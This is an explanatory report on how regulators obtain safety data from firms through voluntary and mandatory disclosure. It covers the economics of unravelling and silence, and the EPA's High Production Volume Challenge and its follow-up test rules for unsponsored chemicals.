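# Voluntary and mandatory disclosure of safety data to regulators

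## How regulators obtain safety data from industry

Safety data are records that show whether a product or process harms people, such as toxicity studies, clinical trials, crash and failure reports, customer complaints, and measurements of chimney emissions. Firms hold most of them. A regulator, the public body that writes or enforces an industry's safety rules, can get them through voluntary or mandatory disclosure. Disclosure is voluntary when no law requires the firm to give the data, and mandatory when the firm has a legal duty to give them and faces a penalty if it does not. Most regulators rely on both, often with the same firms.

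Many of the US government's requests for information are not strictly mandatory. In 2003 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that approves federal agencies' questionnaires, estimated that 38.4% of the requests it had authorised were mandatory, with civil or criminal sanctions for not answering. Another 39.7% were conditions for getting a benefit, such as a licence, and 21.9% were voluntary. These figures cover every kind of federal form, not just those about safety. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) cite them in *Seeking Truth for Power*, a study of how American regulators get information from firms, and suspect that many more voluntary requests never reach the office.

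### What the firm knows and what the regulator needs

Firms routinely learn about the risks of their products through their own tests and complaints from customers and workers. IBM, for instance, built databases that tracked the chemicals in its factories, its employees' exposure to them and the employees' medical histories. Tobacco companies knew that cigarettes were dangerous, and chemical firms knew that vinyl chloride was, decades before any government did.

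Trying to reproduce a company's research without its help is slow and may fail. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was building its case for regulating tobacco in the 1990s, it had a laboratory test whether manufacturers were adding nicotine to cigarettes. Staff ran the tests hundreds of times, almost around the clock, and got no usable results. The agency learned far more from industry insiders and from patent applications in which the companies boasted of their methods for controlling nicotine.

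The data a regulator needs depends on the task. To write a rule, it has to know how large the harm is, what causes it, what firms could do differently and what that would cost. An air bag requirement, for example, might save drivers but injure small passengers and raise the price of new, safer cars. To spot a defect, a regulator needs failure reports detailed enough to separate one cause from another. After the blowouts of Firestone tyres around 2000, American officials had to work out how much was due to heat, underinflation, the tyre or the vehicle. Checking compliance takes regular measurements, which polluters collect and certify under US air pollution law. To approve a product, a regulator needs all the test results, including unfavourable ones. Eli Lilly left overseas deaths out of its application to sell the drug Oraflex in the United States, where it later reportedly killed about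 fifty people.

A firm's incentive to provide safety data also depends on whether the regulator is considering a licence or a new rule. A licence applicant wants a decision, and the regulator can refuse to make one until the file is complete. A firm facing a new rule would often prefer no decision, so it benefits from gaps in the evidence.

### From an open call to an order

The weakest way to get data is an open call for evidence, in which the regulator publishes a question and waits for responses. Industry usually sends the most responses, and Coglianese and colleagues consider these mostly self-serving.

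A request to named firms is a little stronger, because the regulator can see which ones have not answered. In 2000 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) surveyed about 1,800 water systems. It mailed questionnaires to the medium and large systems and sent people to collect data from 603 small ones. The response rate was 90% among the small systems and 69% overall, which suggests that visiting in person helps. After the attacks of September 2001, the EPA asked several dozen chemical plants to let it look at their security, a more sensitive request that it had little legal power to enforce, and only a few cooperated.

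In a negotiated agreement, firms promise specific data or tests. The EPA used such agreements for suspect chemicals in its early years, arguing that they took less staff time than a formal rule and kept relations friendly. GAO's *EPA Implementation of Selected Aspects of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1982), a review by Congress's audit office, found the approach reasonable but noted that the agreements could not be enforced, which it considered a major shortcoming. The EPA's only remedy was to start writing a rule. vLex's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. USEPA* shows that an environmental group sued in part because the agency had accepted voluntary programmes where the group thought the law called for rules. According to ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1984), the court held that the EPA had broken its duty either to begin a rule or to publish its reasons for not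 doing so. The EPA's present procedures, in eCFR's *Procedures Governing Testing Consent Agreements and Test Rules*, provide for enforceable agreements. Talks lapse after six months unless the agency extends them, and if they lapse, it can turn to a rule. A manufacturer that refuses to sign cannot block an agreement if the others are able to do the testing.

The next method is a request backed by a legal power, held in reserve, to compel the data. European competition law is not safety law, but it contains an unusually clear example. Under Article 18 of the relevant regulation (reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Requests for information*, 2004), the European Commission may ask a company for information "by simple request or by decision", and only the decision is binding. The Commission sent Eurofield, a French maker of synthetic turf, a simple request in June 2023, suspected that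 the reply was incomplete, and issued a binding decision that October.

Under a standing duty to report, a firm must report every listed event and submit every listed kind of study it comes to hold, without being asked. The list is hard to write because the regulator has to know in advance what matters, and firms seldom volunteer anything beyond it.

An order to test is the strongest tool because it can produce data that do not yet exist. When the EPA adopts a rule requiring tests on a chemical, each manufacturer subject to the rule has 30 days to commit to the testing or apply for an exemption. These powers have limits. The National Law Review reported that when the Vinyl Institute, a trade body, challenged one of the EPA's test orders, a federal appeals court accepted the agency's choice of an order over a slower rule but found too little evidence that the agency had properly assessed existing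 information.

### Who can face a penalty, and for what

Even when a firm is free to ignore a regulator's question, it may commit an offence by answering falsely. According to *909. False Statement*, an archived page of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, a false statement to the federal government can be a crime even if it was voluntary and unsworn. False answers are treated differently from silence because they may lead a regulator to approve something dangerous, whereas a regulator that gets no answer knows it lacks the data. Similarly, *Avoiding risks when responding to competition authority information requests*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that companies need not reply to the European Commission's simple requests, but the Commission can fine them for an incorrect or misleading reply.

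Omitting data from a voluntary disclosure may not be a crime. To punish a failure to disclose, prosecutors must prove that the defendant had a duty to disclose the fact at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *914. Concealment*. Whether someone who discloses voluntarily has this duty is unsettled. Law Journal Newsletters' *Less Isn't Always More* (2019) compares two prosecutions of defendants who had dealt voluntarily with the government. The court found no duty in one case and a duty in the other, though the defendant in the second was later acquitted. So a firm that holds ten studies and volunteers only the seven favorable ones, all of them genuine, may have broken no law. If the regulator first gets the firm to state in writing that the set is complete, the firm has made a false statement.

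| Way of asking | Who has to answer | What can bring a penalty, apart from a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open call for evidence | Nobody | Nothing |
| Request to named firms | Nobody | Nothing, unless another law requires the missing fact |
| Negotiated agreement | The firms that sign | Breaking the agreement, if it is enforceable |
| Request with a backstop power | Nobody, until the regulator uses the power | After that, silence, lateness and gaps |
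| Standing duty to report | Every firm the law covers | Silence, lateness and gaps |
| Order to test | Every firm the order covers | Failing to run the tests or to hand over the results |

The penalty usually falls on the firm, but it can also fall on executives or parent companies. Since 2002, American law has required chief executives to personally certify their companies' financial filings, and the Commission held Eurofield's former parent company jointly liable for Eurofield's fine.

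Coglianese and colleagues point out that everyone can see when a firm sends nothing, but if it sends something, an omission is extremely difficult to prove. Eurofield's second reply was also incomplete, and the European Commission could tell because it had documents from surprise inspections to compare with the company's answers. *Commission fines Eurofield SAS and Unanime Sport SAS for providing incomplete information* reports that once the companies decided to cooperate, they produced the documents that officials had identified as omitted, along with further information that officials had not known was missing. The fine was about €172,000, or 0.3% of turnover less a 30% discount for cooperating. It was the Commission's first for an incomplete answer in an antitrust investigation, under a regulation that had applied since 2004.

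### Two kinds of missing data

Completeness is how much of the relevant data held by all relevant firms, including unfavourable results, reaches the regulator. Data can be missing because some firms do not take part (a participation gap) or because participating firms leave out some of what they hold (a selection gap).

Suppose ten firms make the same kind of solvent and each holds ten studies of it. Of the 100 studies, 20 show harm. The regulator asks for all of them, but four firms, which together hold 12 of the harmful results, do not reply. This leaves a participation gap of 40 studies. Two of the six firms that reply each withhold three harmful results, which adds a selection gap of six studies. The regulator receives 54 studies, of which two show harm. That is a rate of just under 4%, compared with 20% across all 100 studies.

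The regulator can use a list of manufacturers to identify the four firms that did not reply, but the 54 studies it received do not reveal that six others are missing. A high participation rate would not rule out such omissions. If all ten firms had replied but each had left out its harmful results, the regulator would have had 80 studies and no sign of harm.

### What a trade body adds and what it can hide

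Much of this information reaches regulators through trade bodies, which are associations that represent or serve the firms in an industry. When the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2003), revised its rules on confidential information, it heard from ten trade bodies and nine individual manufacturers. A trade body gives the regulator one point of contact instead of dozens. It can also pool firms' figures and remove the names, so that no company has to expose its own record to rivals, journalists or the regulator's enforcement staff. Some firms will share data only on those terms.

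Pooling data through a trade association can hide both a firm with a serious safety problem and a firm that does not report. Suppose ten solvent makers of equal size report leaks through their association. Nine have one leak per thousand drums and the tenth has eleven. The association reports an average of two, so nobody outside it learns of the tenth firm's problem. If the tenth firm reports nothing, it has told the regulator nothing false, but the average falls to one and the industry looks safer. Unless the association says how many members replied, the regulator cannot tell that a firm is missing.

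Joint disclosure of safety data does not have to be anonymous. For example, firms that test a chemical together under an EPA rule must give the agency a list of every consortium member, signed by each one.

A trade association may also help to keep its members quiet. Coglianese and colleagues list expulsion from the association as one way an industry punishes a firm that talks to the regulator. A former executive of a large retailer told them that after his company cooperated, it "took a lot of hits" from the association's leaders, and that competitors later tried to delay its building projects.

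### Why firms hold back

Firms worry about disclosure partly for commercial reasons. Safety files often contain formulas, manufacturing methods, sales figures or customers' names, and in the United States anyone may request an agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts confidential business information, meaning trade secrets and other commercial or financial information that a firm keeps private. The regulator still receives this information, but the exemption stops it from passing the information on. Under NHTSA's 2003 rule, a firm had to mark each confidential page, supply a second version for the public and justify its claim. If the law required the data, the firm had to show that release would probably cause "substantial competitive harm", a test that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2019. If the firm had volunteered the data, it only had to show that it did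 not ordinarily make them public. An appeals court had drawn that distinction in 1992 to keep firms cooperating.

Disclosure also raises fears of lawsuits. Graham (2001), in *Information as Risk Regulation*, found that when a national panel proposed public reporting of medical mistakes, hospitals feared liability at least as much as losing patients. Food companies facing compulsory nutrition labels feared lawsuits and further action by state legislators. European competition law addresses part of this concern. Under Article 28 of the regulation (EUR-Lex, 2009), officials may use the information they collect only for the purpose for which they acquired it.

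The prospect of stricter rules also affects disclosure, and it affects a whole industry at once. Coglianese and colleagues model this as a game between two firms that hold information the regulator wants. If both stay silent, each gets a payoff of 10. If only one discloses, it gets 8 and the silent firm gets 0. If both disclose, each gets 6. Neither gains by disclosing while the other stays silent, so both can remain silent. But if firm B is better placed to live with regulation, so that disclosing alone earns it 11, B does better by disclosing whatever firm A does. A, seeing this, also discloses, to get 4 rather than 0. Something like this happened in the 1970s, when aerosol makers were resisting a ban on propellants that damage the ozone layer. S.C. Johnson, which had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier, announced that it would stop using the harmful ones, which showed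 officials that a ban was feasible. Economists have also argued that firms can be led to disclose even without a firm like B, if the regulator treats missing data as bad news.

A firm can avoid having to disclose safety problems by not looking for them. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argues that American environmental law rewards this, because it seldom requires polluters to study the harm they do, and those who volunteer bad news tend to face fines and new restrictions. Carmakers made a related complaint to NHTSA, that publishing their defect data would be unfair to the companies that worked hardest at collecting customers' reports, since their records would look worst.

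Wagner counts trade-secret protection among the things that help firms conceal harm, while Coglianese and colleagues want regulators to keep some dealings private because sources will otherwise stop sharing information. The public loses little if a formula or an informant's name is withheld, but if the list of studies is secret too, outside scientists cannot notice that one is missing.

The cases below include voluntary schemes that worked in nuclear power and aviation, one that failed for nanomaterials, and legal duties that chemical and pesticide firms evaded. They cover this range because legal duties would seem the obvious solution if we looked only at failed voluntary schemes, and pointless if we looked only at evaded duties. Government testing of unreleased AI models comes after these cases because it has the shortest record.

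## When silence reveals bad news: the economics of voluntary disclosure

In what economists call unravelling, firms that are free to stay silent disclose everything they know, including bad results, because silence looks worse than the truth. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, set out this argument for a monopolist whose customers cannot see the quality of the goods. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave a more general version and used the example of a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator.

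If unravelling worked perfectly, a regulator would need a law against lying but no law requiring firms to disclose. Grossman reached that conclusion for disclosure that costs nothing, and advised "extreme caution" about extending it to costly disclosure.

### How unravelling works

Suppose five firms make the same kind of machine and each has tested its own for safety. The machines score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the safest. Each firm knows its own score and wants the regulator to think as well of it as possible. It can disclose the score or say nothing, but it cannot lie. The regulator knows the scores run from 1 to 5, and it credits each silent firm with the average score of all the silent firms.

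If nobody discloses, the regulator credits every firm with a 3. The firms that scored 4 and 5 can do better by disclosing, so they do. This lowers the average score of the firms that remain silent, which gives the next firm a reason to disclose.

| Scores of the silent firms | What the regulator credits them with | Who does better by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
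| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

The worst firm gains nothing by disclosing, but by then the regulator already knows its score. These steps need not happen one after another, since each firm can work through the table itself and disclose immediately. The result holds for any number of firms because, unless all the silent firms have the same score, the best of them scores above their average and would gain by disclosing.

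Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that may hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller can label a box vaguely but not falsely. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If a box has no label, the buyer should conclude that it is empty. The buyer can work this out without any experience of the seller, just by understanding what the seller wants. This kind of inference would be useful to a regulator facing a new technology that has no track record.

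In Milgrom's model, the seller has many pieces of data and can report them as precisely or as vaguely as it likes. A buyer who can detect withholding assumes the worst that is consistent with the report, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The seller's best response is to disclose everything.

All of this assumes that disclosure is free and that the regulator can verify the data, knows that the firm holds data, and interprets silence sceptically. Each of these four assumptions can fail in safety regulation, with different results.

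### When the regulator cannot check the data

If firms could claim a score of 5 without proof, all five would claim it and the regulator would learn nothing. Grossman therefore limits the argument to facts that an outsider can check, such as the number of oranges in a box, and excludes promises that a product will make the buyer happy. Similarly, a regulator can ask for the raw records of a toxicity study, which it can check, instead of asking whether the product is safe.

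Grossman shows that a warranty can serve the same purpose when quality is too hard to verify. A carmaker may be unable to prove that its cars are well built, but it can promise to pay if one breaks down. This promise costs much less if the cars are good, so buyers can infer that a seller who refuses to make it probably has bad cars.

It is harder to verify that a firm has left nothing out. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and acknowledges that this is extreme.

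Milgrom also considers a buyer who can only take in a few results. The seller then reports its best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. For example, if a firm has run ten tests and submits three, with scores of 9, 8 and 8, the regulator should assume that the other seven scored 8 or less. But it can only assume this if it knows that the firm ran ten. Milgrom suggested that others study sellers who hold an unknown number of results. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), economists who did so found in several models that unravelling fails if the amount of evidence is uncertain and the firm cannot prove that it has no more.

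### When the regulator does not know who has data

The best-known of these models, from Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), explains why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts even when publishing it would not affect future earnings. In the model, investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has no information or is withholding it, so a manager with bad news can appear to have no news by staying silent.

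The same reasoning applies to safety scores. Suppose there are many firms, with true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the average is ½. Each firm has data on its score with probability p, regardless of the score. A firm without data cannot prove that it has none.

Let x* be the score at which a firm with data does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. Firms with data disclose scores above x* and hide scores below it. For a firm at x* to be indifferent, the regulator must credit silent firms with exactly x*. There are two groups of silent firms:

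- Firms without data make up a share 1 − p of all firms, and their average score is ½.
- Firms hiding a score below x* make up a share p·x* of all firms, and their average score is x*/2.

The regulator credits silence with the average over both groups, which gives

x* = [(1 − p)·½ + p·x*·(x*/2)] / [(1 − p) + p·x*]

Multiplying both sides by twice the denominator and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

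p·x*² + 2(1 − p)·x* − (1 − p) = 0

Its positive solution is x* = [√(1 − p) − (1 − p)] / p. Since p equals (1 − √(1 − p)) × (1 + √(1 − p)), this simplifies to

x* = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

*Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2012) gives the model's general equation, which leads to the same threshold, x*, when the scores are uniform. Because the scores are uniform, x* is also the fraction of firms that stay silent among those that have data.

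| Chance that a firm holds data | Firms with data that stay silent | Silent firms per 1,000 | How many of those are hiding data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 707 | 207 |
| 90% | 24% | 316 | 216 |
| 99% | 9% | 100 | 90 |

At 50%, most silent firms have no data. The regulator credits every silent firm with 0.41, which is the correct average for silent firms as a whole. But that is too low for the firms without data, whose average is 0.5, and about twice the true average of the firms withholding data.

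When the regulator is 99% sure that each firm has data, the worst 9% of firms with data can still stay silent, and they are the firms a safety regulator most needs to find. Nine out of ten silent firms are then hiding bad results, but the regulator cannot tell which. To reduce the 9% to 1%, the regulator would have to be about 99.99% sure that each firm had data.

More testing can at first increase the number of firms that hide bad results. That number is 207 per 1,000 firms when half of them have data, rises to 250 when three-quarters do, and then falls. Until nearly all firms test, a firm can still plausibly say that it has not tested.

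These percentages depend on the uniform distribution, but the pattern holds for any continuous distribution. In the Stanford lecture notes *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith proves that some firms with data always stay silent, that the threshold is always below the average score, and that it rises with the chance that a firm has no data. Smith considers the model a good fit for clinical trials, because outsiders cannot predict when results will arrive, and a poor fit for company earnings, because a firm almost always knows something about its own earnings. By the same reasoning, a drug company could credibly claim to have no data on a rare side effect, but a factory that measures its chimney emissions every day could not claim to have none on those emissions.

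The regulator can take this excuse away without seeing any results, as long as it knows that a test took place. A list of every test a firm has started would be enough, whether the product is a drug or an AI model.

### When disclosure is costly

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) assumed that everyone knows the firm has data, but that disclosing them costs a fixed amount c. A firm then discloses only if its score minus c is higher than the score the regulator would assume if it stayed silent. If scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and firms below a threshold T stay silent, their average score is T/2, so the threshold satisfies T − c = T/2, or T = 2c. If disclosure costs 0.1, the worst 20% of firms stay silent, and at a cost of 0.5 or more they all do. The regulator estimates silent firms' scores correctly on average, but it knows only that each one is below T.

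For safety data, the cost of disclosing, c, includes the trade secrets a firm may lose and the lawsuits and fines it may face. These costs differ between firms, and outsiders cannot see them. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) model such costs in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treating Dye's firm without data as one whose cost of disclosing is infinite. They find that costs do not always prevent full disclosure. If disastrous results are common enough, silence can look so bad that even a firm with poor results will disclose them despite the cost. They also fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts, many of which contained bad news, contrary to what models with a single fixed cost predict. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear lawsuits for disclosing late. However, this evidence is about investors, who respond to bad news by paying less for shares,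 whereas a regulator may respond by banning the product.

The risk of new regulation can stop unravelling before it starts. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson point out in *Securing Truth for Power* that a regulator can use what one firm discloses to regulate the entire sector, and that the firm cannot take the information back. In the example with five firms, the firm that scored 5 discloses because the regulator will then think better of it. But if the regulator uses the data to write a rule that binds all five, the best firm also bears the cost of the rule and may gain nothing by standing out. If that firm stays silent, the average among the silent firms does not fall, and the next firm has no new reason to disclose.

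Unravelling is more likely when a regulator judges firms one by one, as in licensing, than when it decides whether an industry needs a rule.

### When the regulator gives silence the benefit of the doubt

Suppose the regulator in the first example assumes every silent firm has the industry average score of 3 and never revises that assumption. The firms that scored 4 and 5 disclose, the firm that scored 3 is indifferent, and the other two stay silent permanently. A regulator might behave like this because it trusts the industry, or because the law requires positive evidence of harm before it can act.

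Shoppers seem not to assume the worst about unlabelled food. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026), which studies how buyers choose between AI systems of unknown quality, cites research on nutrition labels. When labelling was voluntary, makers of healthy foods tended to label them and makers of unhealthy foods often did not. Compulsory labels then changed what people bought. If shoppers had already been assuming the worst, they would have learned little from the new labels. According to the paper, AI developers can likewise publicise their best test scores and say less about safety risks.

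A regulator should be better than a shopper at inferring bad news from silence, but it needs to know a good deal about the industry. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) find that a strategically sophisticated decision-maker who is well informed about the subject and the parties' motives may be able to get all the relevant information even if the parties don't compete. If the decision-maker lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition between parties is generally not enough, although it can help if their interests are sufficiently opposed. The members of a trade body don't meet that condition if they all want to avoid the same rule.

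A regulator can also make scepticism its official policy by openly treating missing data as unfavourable to the firm. This is called adverse inference, and a German drug assessor used it with the antidepressant reboxetine. Announcing the policy in advance matters because firms need to know the consequences of withholding data when they decide whether to disclose.

Adverse inference can produce more disclosure than a regulator's best guess about silent firms. Suppose that in Dye's model the regulator assigns every silent firm a score of 0. Every firm with data then discloses, however bad its score, and only firms without data stay silent. But those firms' true average is 0.5, so a regulator that wanted only the most accurate estimate would raise its opinion of silent firms, and firms with bad data would stop disclosing. Smith gives an example with three possible scores in which full disclosure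 collapses for this reason. To prevent that, the regulator has to keep to its policy even when it suspects that a particular silent firm has nothing to hide.

Treating silence as bad news is unfair to firms that have no data and cannot afford to get any. Regulators also need legal authority to do it. A licensing body can turn down an incomplete application, but an agency that wants to restrict a product already on sale usually has to show a court some evidence of harm, and a firm's silence may not count.

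### Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing

Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, argue that mandatory disclosure can backfire, because a firm that has to publish whatever it finds has less reason to look. In their model, each firm decides whether to pay for information about how dangerous its product is. It can publish good news and withhold bad news if disclosure is voluntary, but has to publish both if disclosure is mandatory.

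The uniform scores from Dye's model illustrate this. Suppose disclosure is voluntary and half the firms have tested, so the regulator credits a silent firm with 0.414. An untested firm receives that score. A firm that tests will publish a score above 0.414 and hide a lower one, so it receives 0.586 on average. Testing is therefore worth 0.172 to the firm, and it will test if the cost is below that.

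Under a duty to disclose, the regulator has no reason to suspect an untested firm of hiding anything, so it credits the firm with the overall average of 0.5. A firm that tests and publishes whatever it finds also gets 0.5 on average. The firm therefore gains nothing by testing, and any cost will deter it. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, testing has some value even under a duty, because a firm that knows its risk can set a better price, but always less value than under voluntary disclosure.

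They conclude that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure could be better for society. Firms run more tests when disclosure is voluntary, and buyers benefit when the extra tests show that a product is safer than they thought. A regulator looking for hazards benefits much less, because firms do not publish the extra tests that turn out badly.

The argument depends on who pays when a product hurts someone. It holds if the firm is never liable, and also if it is liable only for negligence, because firms in the model then take enough care to avoid paying. Under strict liability, the firm pays for any harm, however careful it was. Buyers know they will be compensated, so they do not mind the risk, and the firm gains nothing by hiding it. Whether disclosure is mandatory therefore makes no difference. If users can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug with meals, a strictly liable firm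 wants to publish bad news because it pays less compensation when they take care.

Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the government can at least sometimes find out whether a firm holds data, because it can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. Without an effective power of this kind, a firm that is required to disclose can test in private and hide a bad result, just as it could if disclosure were voluntary.

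Other researchers describe the same problem in banking and AI. Leitner and Yilmaz (2017), in *Regulating a Model*, study banks that build several models of their own risks and choose which to show their regulator. The regulator can find the others by monitoring the bank, but monitoring leads the bank to produce less information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage AI developers from examining their own practices closely.

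The usual reply is that the law can require firms to test as well as disclose. If every firm has to run the test, no firm can gain by staying ignorant or claim to have no data. Polinsky and Shavell set this option aside in a footnote, arguing that it would not be feasible if the government cannot see what information costs each firm. That is a good reason to expect such a law to require some tests that are not worth their cost, but it does not show that firms would avoid the tests. A regulator may reasonably accept some waste when a product could kill people. The EPA's test orders already require this kind of testing for chemicals.

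A duty to test removes the problem only for the tests it covers. Grossman notes that a buyer with a few specific questions can ask them, and that broad disclosure laws seem useful when buyers do not know what to ask. A house, for instance, has too many possible defects to list. But under these laws, sellers who fear lawsuits disclose so much that buyers can no longer find the facts that matter.

Firms may also run tests that nobody ordered and publish only the favorable results. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) reviews two findings on this problem. Gentzkow and Kamenica found that if outsiders can see the testing and firms can prove what they found, disclosure requirements do not change the outcome. Henry (2009) found that when research is hidden, firms may do more of it than they otherwise would, to counter the suspicion that they are showing only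 selected results. Both findings suggest that a regulator gains a lot from seeing which tests firms run, even before it asks for the results.

### Conditions for complete voluntary disclosure

In theory, firms will volunteer all their safety data if the following conditions hold. Real schemes meet them to different degrees.

1. The regulator can verify the data and knows what to ask for.
2. The regulator knows which tests each firm has run, so a firm with bad results cannot pass for one with none.
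3. Disclosing bad results costs a firm less than staying silent, counting lawsuits, penalties and lost trade secrets.
4. A firm with good results gains by standing out, and does not simply help to bring a costly rule on itself and its competitors.
5. The regulator treats missing data as bad news, tells firms so in advance and has the legal authority to act on it.
6. Firms cannot do better by not testing, either because the law requires the tests or because the regulator treats an untested product as if it had failed.

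## Industrial chemicals and nanomaterials: two voluntary programmes of the US Environmental Protection Agency

In 1998 the EPA asked chemical manufacturers to volunteer basic safety data on about 2,800 widely used chemicals. Firms promised data on nearly nine in ten of the eligible chemicals, but many of the data came late or not at all. In 2008 the agency made a similar request about nanomaterials, materials engineered at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. Firms submitted information on about a tenth of the nanomaterials the agency believed to be on the market, including very little evidence on whether they were harmful.

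### The evidence needed to order a test

The EPA could already require tests under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, but until 2016 it first had to make three formal findings about each chemical. Denison (2007), in *High Hopes, Low Marks*, an assessment of the 1998 programme for the advocacy group Environmental Defense, sets them out:

1. The chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or firms produce it in substantial quantities and large amounts may reach people or the environment.
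2. The existing data are not good enough to determine or predict its effects.
3. Testing is necessary to get the missing data.

Denison calls this a Catch-22, because the agency needed evidence about a chemical before it could make anyone produce evidence about it. The exposure finding let the agency require testing without toxicity data, but manufacturers also held much of the exposure data. The EPA then had to take public comments, analyse the cost and get approval from the Office of Management and Budget. In thirty years the agency secured testing of about 200 chemicals, 60 of them through agreements with industry, out of the tens of thousands in commerce.

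In 1998, the public knew little about even the most common chemicals. The EPA looked that year for basic public data on six topics, such as birth defects and harm to fish. It found none for 43% of high-volume chemicals and a full set for only 7%.

### How the High Production Volume Challenge worked

The EPA launched the High Production Volume Challenge in late 1998 with Environmental Defense and two trade bodies, the American Petroleum Institute and what is now the American Chemistry Council. It covered 2,782 chemicals that firms had reported making or importing in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. The agency published the list and invited firms to "sponsor" chemicals on it, alone or in groups that shared the cost.

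A sponsor first summarised the existing studies and submitted a plan for filling the gaps. The EPA posted both on its website and allowed 120 days for comments. The sponsor was then to run any remaining tests and submit the final data by the end of 2004. Firms could also work through a parallel international programme, which did not formally require a test plan and gave the public no chance to comment. In January 2000 every sponsored chemical was in the American programme, but by July 2004, 851 of them were only in the international one. The EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program* describes this shift as a concern, because the public could see less of the data.

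From the start, the agency kept compulsory testing as a fallback. Its notice describing the programme, *Data Collection and Development on High Production Volume (HPV) Chemicals* (2000), listed possible rules alongside the voluntary work. On the same day, 26 December 2000, the agency proposed a rule to compel tests on 37 chemicals that had no sponsor. Firms that volunteered after that date had to supply full copies of their studies, while those that had signed up earlier could send summaries. This gave firms a reason to commit early, but it left the EPA with less of the raw evidence it would need to check their work.

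### What the sponsors delivered

By July 2004, 401 companies and 103 consortia had sponsored 2,222 chemicals, which the EPA said exceeded all expectations. That total includes some chemicals that were not on the original list. Three years later, Denison counted 2,164 chemicals for which industry was responsible, leaving out those that were not on the original list, that the agency had exempted or that governments had sponsored.

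| Progress by July 2007 | Chemicals | Share of the 2,164 |
|---|---|---|
| A firm had promised data | 1,899 | 88% |
| A firm had made a first submission | 1,515 | 70% |
| A firm had made a final submission | 959 | 44% |

The final submissions had been due two and a half years earlier. Firms got public credit as soon as they volunteered, so they had less to gain from finishing. Sponsors of 31 chemicals in the American programme had not sent a first submission more than three and a half years after the deadline. In April 2004 the agency wrote to sponsors who were behind schedule, warning that if nothing arrived by the end of the year, it would treat their chemicals as unsponsored, which would make them candidates for compulsory testing.

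Sponsors' first submissions to the programme drew on about 11,600 existing studies, 59% of which had not been public before. Firms could therefore take part cheaply by releasing old studies instead of paying for new ones. They proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the required data points.

For another 30–40% of the data points, sponsors proposed estimates based on computer models that predict toxicity from a chemical's structure, or on results from similar chemicals. These methods save money and laboratory animals, but they work only if the chemicals are alike. When sponsors proposed treating several chemicals as one category, EPA staff or Environmental Defense disputed the grouping in nearly half of the proposals they reviewed. In 83% of all the submissions they reviewed, at least one of them thought more testing was or might be needed.

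Denison also warned that a sponsor could accept a model's estimate when it was favourable and run a real test only when the model predicted harm. The sponsor would then report a mixture of methods chosen to make the chemical look safe. He proposed requiring firms to report every result from every method they had tried.

Environmental Defense graded sponsors' initial submissions, and the average grade fell from 3.4 out of 4 in 2001 to 1.8 in 2006. The group was a critic of the industry as well as a founder of the programme, and many sponsors later revised their work. But the EPA also found gaps in at least two of the first five final submissions for which it drafted hazard assessments. It could point out the gaps but had no power to make sponsors fix them.

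The American Chemistry Council helped to recruit sponsors but was a poor source of information on their progress. According to Denison, industry abandoned a promised public tracking system, and the council repeatedly claimed that the programme had delivered complete data on more than 2,200 chemicals. Environmental Defense ended up building the only up-to-date public record of what each firm had submitted.

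Trade bodies later announced their own programme for 574 chemicals whose production had since passed a million pounds a year. Firms sponsored 40% of these, compared with 88% in the EPA's programme, and had published no data on them by July 2007. This suggests that the agency's involvement mattered, although firms may also have tired of the exercise by then.

### The chemicals that nobody sponsored

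A total of 265 chemicals, known as orphans, still had no sponsor in 2007. The EPA had proposed a rule for 37 of them in December 2000 but did not finalize it until March 2006. The final rule covered 17 chemicals, according to the EPA's *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals* (2006), and the agency soon dropped one more.

For many of the others, the EPA did not know enough about exposure to justify a test rule. To gather that evidence, it issued another rule in August 2006, using a separate power in the Act to demand information that firms already had. The rule required manufacturers of 243 orphans, later reduced to 208, to report their production, exposure figures and unpublished safety studies.

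The EPA (2008) next proposed to require tests on 19 chemicals, after making preliminary findings on quantity, exposure and missing data for each. It did not issue the final rule, *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Second Group of Chemicals* (2011), until January 2011. That October, the EPA's *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Third Group of Chemicals* (2011) added another 15. The three rules thus compelled tests on 50 chemicals in the thirteen years after the programme began.

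That left a final batch of 45 orphan chemicals. Denison and Tracy (2012) explain that the EPA could make the necessary exposure findings for only 23. For the others, it proposed to require firms to notify it before putting the chemical to a significant new use. That would warn the agency if exposure was about to grow, but it would not supply the missing toxicity data in the meantime.

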